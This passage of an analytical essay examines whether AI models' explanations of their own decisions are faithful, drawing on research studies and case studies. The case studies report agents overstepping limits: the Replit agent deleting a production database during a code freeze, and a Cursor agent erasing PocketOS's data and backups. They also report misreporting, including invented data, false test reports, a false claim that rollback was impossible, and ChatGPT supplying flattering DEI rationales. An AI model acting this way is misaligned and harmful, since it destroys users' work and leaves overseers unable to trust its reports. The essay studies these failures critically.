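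These correlations are a rough measure because they compare the words that made each text more likely and don't check what the explanation claims. When Admoni and colleagues used another scoring method, based on the model's internal calculations, the average correlations rose to between 0.39 and 0.46. The two methods agreed on the best of five explanations only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The study is good evidence that answers and explanations often depend on different parts of the input, but its scores are not a reliable way to identify the faithful explanations in an archive.

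In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to everyday business. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two listings for a Nikon camera, describe the same thing. They gave ten datasets to Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B. Each model had to decide whether the records matched, score how much each field had contributed to its decision, and suggest a change to the records that would reverse it.

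The scores depended heavily on how the experimenters phrased the request. They tried a plain instruction, an instruction to reason step by step, and a prompt with ten worked examples. Average agreement between prompts ranged from 0.29 to 0.66, where 1 means that two prompts produced the same ranking of fields and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated. For Claude, it never exceeded 0.37. If a deployer rewrites its prompt, the stored reasons may therefore change even if the model still decides the same way.

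Teofili and colleagues tested the models' importance ratings by removing the fields a model had rated most important and measuring how quickly its accuracy fell. If the ratings are right, accuracy should drop sharply early on, which gives a low score on their measure. The models' own ratings scored between 0.15 and 0.32 on average. Software that finds the important fields by altering the records and querying the model again scored below 0.1.

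The suggested changes are easier to interpret because the experimenters made each change and asked the model again. On average, the decision reversed in 62% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and whether the change was to whole fields or single words. In the other 17% to 38%, the model was wrong about what would change its decision. The software that tests alterations can do better because it keeps searching until the decision reverses, but it needs many extra calls to the model.

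Teofili and colleagues made the search up to ten times more efficient by using the model's explanation to choose which fields to test first. Their method was almost as accurate as the full search. This is probably the best use of an imperfect explanation, because the explanation only has to suggest likely causes, and the experiment then shows which ones mattered.

### Relying on one stored explanation

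Even a weak connection between explanations and decisions can improve thousands of predictions. Suppose a manager at the shop reads several hundred of the month's refusals, with the reasons given, to learn how the agent treats late returns. Some of the reasons will mislead her, but if they resemble the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study, she will predict the agent's behaviour better than she would from the decisions alone. The customer's bank, however, has only one explanation and wants to know why this refund was refused. An average improvement across other people's refunds doesn't establish whether the reason given for this one is true. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers the average case and may be inadequate where safety depends on the worst case.

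Suppose the shop has 10,000 stored explanations. At a misleading rate of 5%, 500 of them would mislead every predictor, and at 15%, 1,500 would. The rest are not necessarily faithful, for the reasons given above, and nothing in the text marks the misleading ones. If an auditor reads 20 explanations chosen at random, the chance that at least one is egregiously misleading is 64% at the lower rate and 96% at the higher one.

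People tend to look up stored explanations when a customer complains or a decision seems wrong, and explanations may be worse in those cases. Teofili and colleagues found that Claude's ratings of its fields were much less faithful when its decision was wrong, by nearly 0.5 on their measure with two of the three prompts. The difference was close to zero for the other two models, and Admoni and colleagues found no consistent relation between correct answers and better explanations. A deployer therefore can't assume either that explanations get worse when decisions are wrong or that they don't.

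Asking a model how confident it is in its answer helps only a little in identifying misleading explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' data, explanations improved predictions by about 12 percentage points when the model reported high confidence and by about 5 when it reported low confidence. But the models hardly ever reported low confidence, so flagging those cases would catch few of the misleading explanations.

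The 5–15% range may also be wrong for a particular product. It comes from yes-or-no questions, most of them about short records with 8 to 13 features, all visible in the prompt. The shop's agent works from a conversation, a policy and tool results, and it may do things other than approve or refuse. The second questions given to the predictors were also very similar to the first, and the gain shrank as they became less similar. The models also had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne and colleagues leave open how well explanations would predict behavior if models had such an incentive, and the hint tests suggest that models disclose some reasons less often than others.

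Real conversations also contain influences that no table of patient features would include. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an automated investigator to find unexpected behaviour in such conversations and look for the cause through counterfactual tests, with 30 responses to each version of the prompt. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. When the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30. In another case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline, while "I love being accepted" left it a comedy.

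Karvonen and colleagues found that the causes of many behaviours in reasoning models were hard to predict, even from a visible trace. They also cite Hase and Potts, whose method for improving explanations gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on a broader set of benchmark questions. A good result on one kind of test may therefore be weak evidence of a good result on another.

The shop could estimate its own rate by running counterfactual tests on a sample. If it tested 200 of its 10,000 explanations and found 10 misleading, it would expect about 490 more among the remaining 9,800, but it wouldn't know which ones. To check the explanation for a disputed refusal, it would have to test that case. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation costs roughly $1–2 in model calls, so investigating the whole archive would cost roughly $10,000–20,000. Even after a full investigation,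 they rely only on the measured effect of each edit, because the investigator's written explanation may be partly wrong or miss an important cause.

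## The Replit deletion and why people believe a model's account of itself

When an agent does something harmful, people usually ask it what happened rather than run a counterfactual test. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software companies, asked a coding agent this in July 2025 after it deleted his database. Part of its answer was true and part was false, and nothing in the wording showed which was which.

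### What the agent wrote and what other evidence showed

The agent came from Replit, whose service builds applications from instructions in ordinary language. It ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. Lemkin was delighted at first. He built a prototype in a few hours and spent $607.70 beyond his subscription in three and a half days, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Then he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports. He had also told it to change nothing without his permission, a restriction programmers call a code freeze.

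During the freeze, the agent deleted the production database, which the live application uses. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent confirmed it and listed the instructions it had broken. It also named the command it had run, `npm run db:push`, which developers normally use to make a database's structure match the application's code. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent wrote that it did this because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it answered 95.

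Lemkin also asked the agent whether he could undo the damage. Replit has a rollback function that returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent replied that rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. Heise points out that the application was only a demonstration. It held real data, though, and Lemkin estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work.

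| Question | The agent's answer | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did it delete production data? | Yes | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| Could a rollback restore the data? | No, every version was gone | The rollback worked, and Replit's documentation said that it covered database changes |
| How much did it delete? | Records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | Press reports repeated the agent's figures |
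| Why did it delete the data? | It panicked | Replit has published no log that would settle this |

The evidence on the last question is thin. Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack noted. Gil reported in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Masad promised a postmortem, but Replit does not appear to have published one. In the agent's own account, the database looked empty before the agent ran the command that supposedly emptied it. An earlier action may have removed the data, or the agent may have misread a query that returned nothing. The agent's statement that it "panicked" doesn't help distinguish between these possibilities, but a timestamped log of commands could.

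A mistake of this kind could do so much damage because Replit was using one database for previews, testing and production, so an error made during development could reach live data. Masad announced that the company was separating development from production, and Replit's current documentation describes a database for each. Replit could make that change without knowing whether the agent's stated motive was accurate.

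Masad also disclosed, in a post quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, which probably explains the false answer about rollback. In many development tools, returning the code to an earlier version leaves the database untouched, so a model without Replit's documentation could easily generate that answer and a software professional could easily believe it.

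Reporters also believed the agent. Analytics India Magazine reported that nobody could reverse the deletion and that "the AI's own logs" confirmed this, but those "logs" were the agent's replies in the chat. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, wrongly reported that the agent had denied the deletion, although Lemkin's screenshots show the agent admitting to it. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the database instead of relying on them.

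### Answers shaped by the question

Three weeks later, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users asked Grok why. One reply attributed the suspension to Grok's statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Another, reported by Gizmodo, denied that the account had been suspended. VICE found other explanations, including software bugs, user complaints and a July update.

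Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to Mediaite's *Grok Rips Elon Musk’s Leadership of AI*. He had an interest in dismissing the political explanation, and "dumb error" explains very little, but his second remark is right whatever caused the suspension. X's staff or software suspended the account without the model's involvement, so the model had no access to the reason unless it appeared in the prompt or in search results.

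The journalist Benj Edwards discussed both cases in an August 2025 Ars Technica article, *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*. He suggested that Grok had probably drawn on conflicting posts it found on X, so it would have repeated the rumours to users who asked about them. He also objected to treating a chatbot as one consistent person who can report on the whole product. A chatbot usually combines a model with moderation software, search and other components, and the model writing the reply may have no information about what the other components did.

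A chatbot will even explain events that never happened. The blogger who writes AI Weirdness opened new conversations with ChatGPT, with no chat history, and complained about advice it had never given. When told it had recommended a giraffe as chief executive, ChatGPT apologised for giving too much weight to charisma and too little to business skill. It may have been answering an absurd complaint with a joke, but it also apologised for telling the blogger to plant radishes too late, and gave the plausible explanation that it had used generic timing better suited to tomatoes and beans.

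Lemkin's agent had more information to draw on, because the deletion was real and the conversation presumably included the agent's own commands and their results. But Lemkin's question already contained every element of the reply that LatestLY quotes, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." The reply was true, but the agent might have written something very similar if Lemkin had been mistaken.

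The engineer Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that such pressure also makes further incompetent replies more likely, because it fills the conversation with admissions of incompetence. Lemkin had even asked the agent for a letter of apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke recommends correcting the model briefly and moving on, or going back to the point just before the mistake and changing the instruction there. He offers no experiment to support the claim about further mistakes, but the advice is still good for an investigator, who needs to avoid dictating the model's answer in the question.

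### A second confession

In April 2026, a similar deletion led to another widely reported confession. Jer Crane, the founder of the rental-software company PocketOS, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had violated.

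The confession soon dominated the coverage. Live Science took its headline, *I violated every principle I was given*, from it. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* was more sceptical and linked the confession's tone to the fawning manner of consumer chatbots. The OECD's public record of the incident, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". That explanation comes from a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated, so it is one model's account of what another model did.

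The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it deleted the data. Anyone with its instructions and a list of its actions could have worked out which rules it broke, but not why it broke them that time after presumably following them at other times.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway let one request erase a storage volume without confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The agent's access token also had broad permissions, which let an error in a test environment reach production. Crane had a motive to blame his suppliers, but an engineer can check each of these claims without asking the agent. Each also suggests a fix. For example, if the backups had been on a separate volume that the agent couldn't reach, PocketOS could have restored its data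 whatever the agent's reason for deleting it.

### What a model can report about itself

Models can have some access to their own workings. When a model rereads a conversation, its network processes the earlier text again, and the resulting internal activity can influence the new reply. It is hard to tell how much of that activity the model can describe correctly.

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by the standard textbook method. Anthropic's researchers could tell that this was wrong only because they had examined the network directly. Their work, published in March 2025, showed that the model combined a rough total with a last digit it had calculated separately.

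Anthropic's later study, *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, published in October 2025, found some genuine self-knowledge. The experimenters first recorded a model's internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters. They then added that activity to the model during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't find the answer by reading the transcript. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even when the activity was added at the most effective strength and place in the network. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

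A second experiment in the same study comes closer to Lemkin's situation. The experimenters inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before the reply, it more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model was evidently using some information about its earlier internal state, but the reason it gave was still false.

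In 2024, Binder and colleagues also found a limited ability in models they trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained on records of the same behaviour, but the advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best in Anthropic's experiments, so newer models may have better access to their own states. But a model that can occasionally detect a single concept is still far from being able to reconstruct why an agent ran a command an hour earlier.

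Explaining a past action is also harder for deployed agents than for models in laboratory experiments, because the provider may have dropped the reasoning trace from earlier turns or the deployer may have changed models. According to heise, the model that admitted the deletion was apparently Sonnet 4, to which Lemkin had switched from Opus 4 because of cost and performance. No published record shows which model ran the command. If it was Opus 4, then Sonnet 4 wrote "I panicked" about a decision Opus 4 had made.

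### Whether explanations help readers catch errors

People have good reason to believe a human confession, since few people admit to serious faults without cause. But a model faces no penalty for admitting one, and its training may have rewarded apologetic replies. Detailed explanations of any kind can also lead readers to trust a model when they shouldn't, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tried to measure this effect.

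The participants were 125 high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each saw DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were correct and four were incorrect, and participants had to judge which were which. They received $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

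Palod and colleagues divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw the answers with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The last two groups saw post-hoc explanations by another model, DeepSeek V3. One group's explanations contained only arguments for the answer, while the other's contained arguments for and against it. The main measure, false trust, is the share of a group's accepted answers that were wrong.

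| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Of the explanations, arguments for and against helped people most in rejecting wrong answers, and the one-sided argument helped least. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations raised false trust compared with no explanation, but their figures contradict this, because the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. They mention this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. They also describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that increased acceptance of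 correct answers while reducing acceptance of wrong ones, but the summary did both as well, by smaller amounts.

Readers of the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted correct ones about 15 percentage points more often. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for readers of the two-sided explanation, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points, such as the one between two-sided explanations and no explanation for wrong answers, could easily be chance. The gains on correct answers from the trace and the one-sided argument are about twice as large and somewhat less likely to be chance. None of the five groups was good at the task, since guessing would give 50% accuracy.

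Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. DeepSeek V3 wrote those arguments after R1 had answered, so they could match R1's process only by coincidence. This is the study's most useful result for anyone who stores rationales, because readers found an outside model's text helpful more often than the text R1 produced while working on the problem.

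Participants also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The problems themselves may explain some of this gap, since wrong answers may tend to come with more confused traces. If so, a confusing trace is a useful warning, and a provider removes that warning by replacing the trace with a fluent summary.

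Earlier evidence for two-sided explanations is weaker. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims. Arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance on the model, but they did not help significantly more than passages from a search engine. Palod and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. A second argument from a model may therefore be less useful than a document the reader can check.

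The participants could earn 25 cents by noticing an error. A manager with a queue of tickets has less reason to look for one, and the officials who cancelled humanities grants using one-line reasons from ChatGPT also had less reason.

### Questions that an agent can usefully answer

An agent can search a long record much faster than a person. If the software gave the agent the command log, Lemkin could ask it which commands changed the production database that afternoon, have it quote each line with its time and result, and then check the quotations against the log. The log has to come from the database or the hosting system, and the agent must not be able to edit it, because Lemkin had already caught the agent producing false test reports.

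A bug report on Replit's user forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, contains both kinds of answer. The agent had wrongly told a user that development and production shared a database. Its correction named the two databases and the setting that selects the production one, which a developer can confirm in minutes. It then attributed the mistake to a habit of making plausible assumptions even when it has the correct facts. That may be true, but the same explanation would fit almost any mistake, and the agent gave it to a user who had apparently asked whether this was a bug. Replit's engineers could test it by giving the agent the same project files several times and counting how often it repeats the mistake.

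An agent can also suggest causes. Lemkin could have asked it for several possible reasons why the database looked empty, including ones that didn't involve the agent. It might have suggested an earlier command, a query to the wrong database and a failed connection. He could have looked for each in the log, or repeated the agent's steps on a copy of the project. Checking a wrong suggestion would have taken a few minutes, whereas he could have lost the data by believing a wrong explanation.

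Asking a model how confident it is can help when it reports low confidence, which Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* treats as a good sign that the answer is untrustworthy. High confidence deserves much less weight, and Lemkin's agent seems to have expressed no doubt about the rollback. Lemkin could have found out whether a rollback would work by reading Replit's documentation. He would also have needed to save a copy of the project before rolling back, because a rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint.

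## The humanities grants cancelled with one-line ChatGPT reasons

In the spring of 2025, Michael McDonald was acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds research, archives and public programmes in history, literature and related subjects. Officials from outside the agency gave him lists of grants with short reasons for cancelling them. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written reasons on those lists so, unlike Lemkin, he did not know he was reading a model's explanations.

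In early April the officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book about a temple theft, lost a $60,000 award. She says the agency had required her to take a year's leave for it. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grantees sued. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Her opinion traces ChatGPT's sentences from the prompt that produced them to the cancellations.

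### From a grant description to a "DEI Rationale"

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and similar subjects. On 12 March NEH leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the new administration's cost-cutting office. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

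Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He submitted the short description of each project to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a factual response in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. The column of descriptions had 1,162 rows. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications or gave them to ChatGPT.

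One of the projects, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that the industry had influenced municipal officials, "impacting waste management and infrastructure codes. #DEI." The explanation is a fair summary of the project, but apart from the hashtag, nothing in it connects plastics to diversity, equity or inclusion. It was also over the length limit, at nearly 180 characters.

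Another project would have made interactive digital copies of flap books, which have paper parts for the reader to lift. The books belong to a medical history library at the University of Minnesota. ChatGPT's reason was that the project addressed a gap in current practice, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The word "inclusivity" is associated with DEI, but the project would only have added an unusual kind of book to those digitised. When lawyers showed McDonald this reason at his deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, he said it "mischaracterizes the grant".

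McDonald also saw no DEI in a plan to digitise African-American newspapers from California, which ChatGPT had marked as DEI for "preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". ChatGPT's reason described the project reasonably well, and the disagreement was about what DEI means. A definition in the prompt might have settled that, but it would not have explained the hashtag on the plastics history.

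### How the prompt invited a justification

The words "relate at all" allowed even a very weak connection to DEI to count. Without a definition of DEI, ChatGPT could include almost anything about history, culture or identity, and most humanities projects concern at least one of these. It answered yes for projects to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany and to digitise old Boston Pops concerts, and the reason it gave was that sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI.

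The format didn't allow "partly" or "unclear", and it limited each response to 120 characters, or about 20 words. It also put the answer first, so each explanation was post-hoc, like the reason in the refund form. After writing "Yes", a model will normally continue with something that supports it, whether or not the support is good.

Fox testified that he wanted to "isolate" further grants to terminate and used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI. The staff had already marked these grants as unrelated to DEI, so if ChatGPT wrongly linked one to DEI, it could give Fox a new reason to cancel it. That kind of error was more likely to matter than a mistaken no, which would only leave the staff's rating unchanged.

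McMahon wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had also inferred from the repeated requests that the two men were looking for reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". She inferred this from how poor the reasons were, and she cites no test of it. Her suspicion is reasonable because models often adapt their answers to a user's preferences, but the low bar and the missing definition could have produced many of the same answers without that tendency. ChatGPT also answered no for some projects.

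A fairly simple test would be to send the same descriptions with a definition of DEI, or ask whether each project was *unrelated* to DEI, and count how many answers changed. It would matter whether Fox used one long conversation, where the pattern of his requests could affect ChatGPT's answers, or a new one for each grant. McMahon's opinion doesn't specify which he did or which version of the model he used.

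The opinion comes closest to a counterfactual test when it compares two projects about veterans. One was a discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, which ChatGPT marked as DEI because it would recognise their contributions. The other offered discussions of war literature to veterans and serving military members and, in separate forums, to residents of West Texas. ChatGPT marked it as not DEI, with the reason "This initiative focuses on veterans." McMahon concluded that the veterans' ancestry made the difference. She is probably right, but the descriptions differed in other ways, so changing only the ancestry in one of them would have given stronger evidence.

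### How the reasons lost their origin

Fox copied ChatGPT's sentences word for word into new spreadsheets and combined them with the staff's ratings. One column was headed "Yes / No DEI?" and another "DEI Rationale". Neither heading named an author, so a reader could easily assume that an official had reviewed each project and recorded a conclusion.

McDonald relied on the "DEI Rationale" column when he tried to save some of the grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the column made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He could see from the text alone that some of the reasons were inadequate, and he objected to those rows. He didn't know that a single vague question had produced all of ChatGPT's answers, which would have given him grounds to reject every one of them. He later testified that he did not consider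 AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

However, knowing where the reasons came from might not have saved any grants. In the same email, McDonald told Fox that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation. McDonald's careful reading was of little use because he had no power to act on the errors he found.

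The grantees received a different explanation. DOGE drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. The version McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI. The government then gave further reasons to the public and to the court.

| Where the reason appeared | Who wrote it | Reason for the cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| "DEI Rationale" column | ChatGPT, copied by Fox | The project relates to DEI |
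| Letter to grantees, 1 April 2025 | DOGE, over McDonald's name | The grant no longer serves the agency's priorities and breaches its terms, and the agency is redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda |
| Post on X, 20 May 2025 | DOGE | Future grants will reward merit and go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes" |
| Court filings | Government lawyers | The cancellations reward merit, end preferential treatment and reduce waste |

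DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had breached the terms of an award, and McMahon found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of the projects. A grantee who had only the letter could not have known that ChatGPT was involved, or even that the project's subject was the problem. Some of the agency's own staff knew little more. Its chief information officer told one grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award without his knowledge.

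Later accounts also differ about who did what. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* states that McDonald cancelled the grants, relying on information from subordinates. His signature was on the letters, but McMahon called his name a "fig leaf" and found that DOGE had made the decisions. Her opinion is inconsistent about the spreadsheets. In the background section she attributes the yes-or-no answers to ChatGPT, but she later says the agency's staff gave DOGE the "Yes / No DEI?" spreadsheets.

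### Whether ChatGPT's answer made a difference

The totals suggest that ChatGPT's yes or no answers in the spreadsheets did not alone determine which grants DOGE cancelled. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. By McMahon's count, DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because it had marked them as related to DEI, so about 420 lost their funding without that mark.

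Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, so the 40 grants DOGE kept were presumably unmarked as well. DOGE therefore cancelled about 420 of roughly 460 unmarked grants, or 91%. The calculation is rough, because the counts come from different documents and the unmarked grants may have differed from the rest in other ways. But it suggests DOGE would have cancelled many of the marked grants whatever ChatGPT had answered.

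Adam Wolfson, another senior official at the agency, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to cancel grants that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration". McDonald described the aim as a "clean slate" after the Biden years. McMahon therefore found two grounds for the cancellations: a perceived connection to DEI and the fact that the previous administration had awarded the grants.

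If an agent would refuse a refund on either of two grounds, a record that lists only one of them is incomplete. The same applies to the grant decisions. The "DEI Rationale" for the plastics history described the project poorly, and it may also have had little effect on whether the project kept its money.

### From 27 documents to about 3,700 more

The government at first presented 27 documents to the court as the complete record of the decision. They contained nothing from DOGE and no mention of keyword searches or ChatGPT.

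Such a gap is serious because US administrative law has a rule against post-hoc justification. When someone challenges a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the court judges the decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The agency's lawyers cannot defend it with better reasons they thought of later. To apply the rule, the court needs the whole record, meaning everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered.

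In December 2025 McMahon held that the 27 documents contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination". She ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence from everyone involved in the decision. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. She wrote that these confirmed the government had not searched for the records in good faith and that the court had received false assurances that the first set was complete.

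The new evidence affected the result. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, before that evidence came out, McMahon found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority. In 2026 she decided that claim in their favour, relying on McDonald's email, the lists Fox had prepared and testimony about who had overruled whom. The plaintiffs could not have reconstructed any of this from the letters.

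The legal rule would probably not have excluded ChatGPT's reasons, because they existed at the time of the decision. Fox had them in his spreadsheets before DOGE sent the letters. They were post-hoc only in relation to ChatGPT's own answer, since it wrote "Yes" before it wrote why. An organisation that has a model write a reason for every case can build up a large file of reasons dated before its decisions, even if nobody has considered any of the cases.

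Courts have some protection against this. McMahon quotes the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, on a citizenship question in the census. That decision requires agencies to offer "genuine justifications" and allows judges to reject contrived ones. But a judge can recognise a contrived reason only with evidence of how it came about. In the grants case, that evidence was the prompt, the original descriptions and Fox's admission that he had not defined the key term.

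Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of the associations asked the court to penalise the government for the lost messages. McMahon refused because the plaintiffs had already proved their case from other records and had not shown that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of the lawsuit. The plaintiffs could read ChatGPT's answers because Fox had pasted them unedited into spreadsheets, which the opinion quotes. This does not settle whether a court can demand the chat logs themselves.

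### The government's defence and the court's answer

The government argued that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Its lawyers said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context of each grant and to "inform DEI rationale". Fox called the answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected it, written the prompt and set the test that each grant had to pass. Neither Fox nor the government could point to a case in which he had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief. She held that once the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

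Fox's testimony weakened the defence further. Lawyers asked him about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. ChatGPT had marked the film as DEI because the massacre affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with the classification and explained that the film was "focused on a singular race". He said this long after the cancellations, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking at the time, but it left the government unable to claim that he had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason.

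McMahon found that in hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's stated reason showed it had marked a grant solely because the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. In the hint experiments, models often left awkward influences out of their reasoning, but here ChatGPT was practically asked for them and wrote them down. Its written reasons gave the plaintiffs direct evidence of discrimination, which they might not have had if officials had made the same choices without recording why.

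### What the ruling covers

McMahon based her decision on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's authority. She did not rule that agencies may not use ChatGPT, though the headline of Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) mentions the technology. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the views it associated with them and because of their link to the Biden administration. It had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to cancel. She also found that DOGE had no power over the grants, because Congress had entrusted them to the agency's chair.

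She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay out the money immediately. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders had made it unclear whether her court could hear such claims about grant money. So although the rule against post-hoc justification helped bring out the evidence, it was not a ground for the final judgment. The judgment also does not bind other courts, because it comes from a district court.

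The accuracy of ChatGPT's reasons made no difference to the constitutional findings. McMahon mocked several of them at length, but she wrote that the problem was the attempt to eliminate grants for the ideas they seemed to express, whether or not the classifications were coherent. On that reasoning, a perfect classifier with a careful definition of DEI would have produced an equally unlawful list. The case doesn't show that better explanations would protect an organisation, or that a court will overturn a decision just because a model wrote a bad reason for it.

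The case does show that a stored rationale's value as evidence depends on what it is used to prove. The sentence about plastics and waste codes was useless as a reason for ending a historian's grant, but alongside the prompt that produced it, it was good evidence of how DOGE had reviewed the grants. McDonald had the sentences without the prompt, so he could only argue about whether each one was right.

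## Private data in reasoning traces

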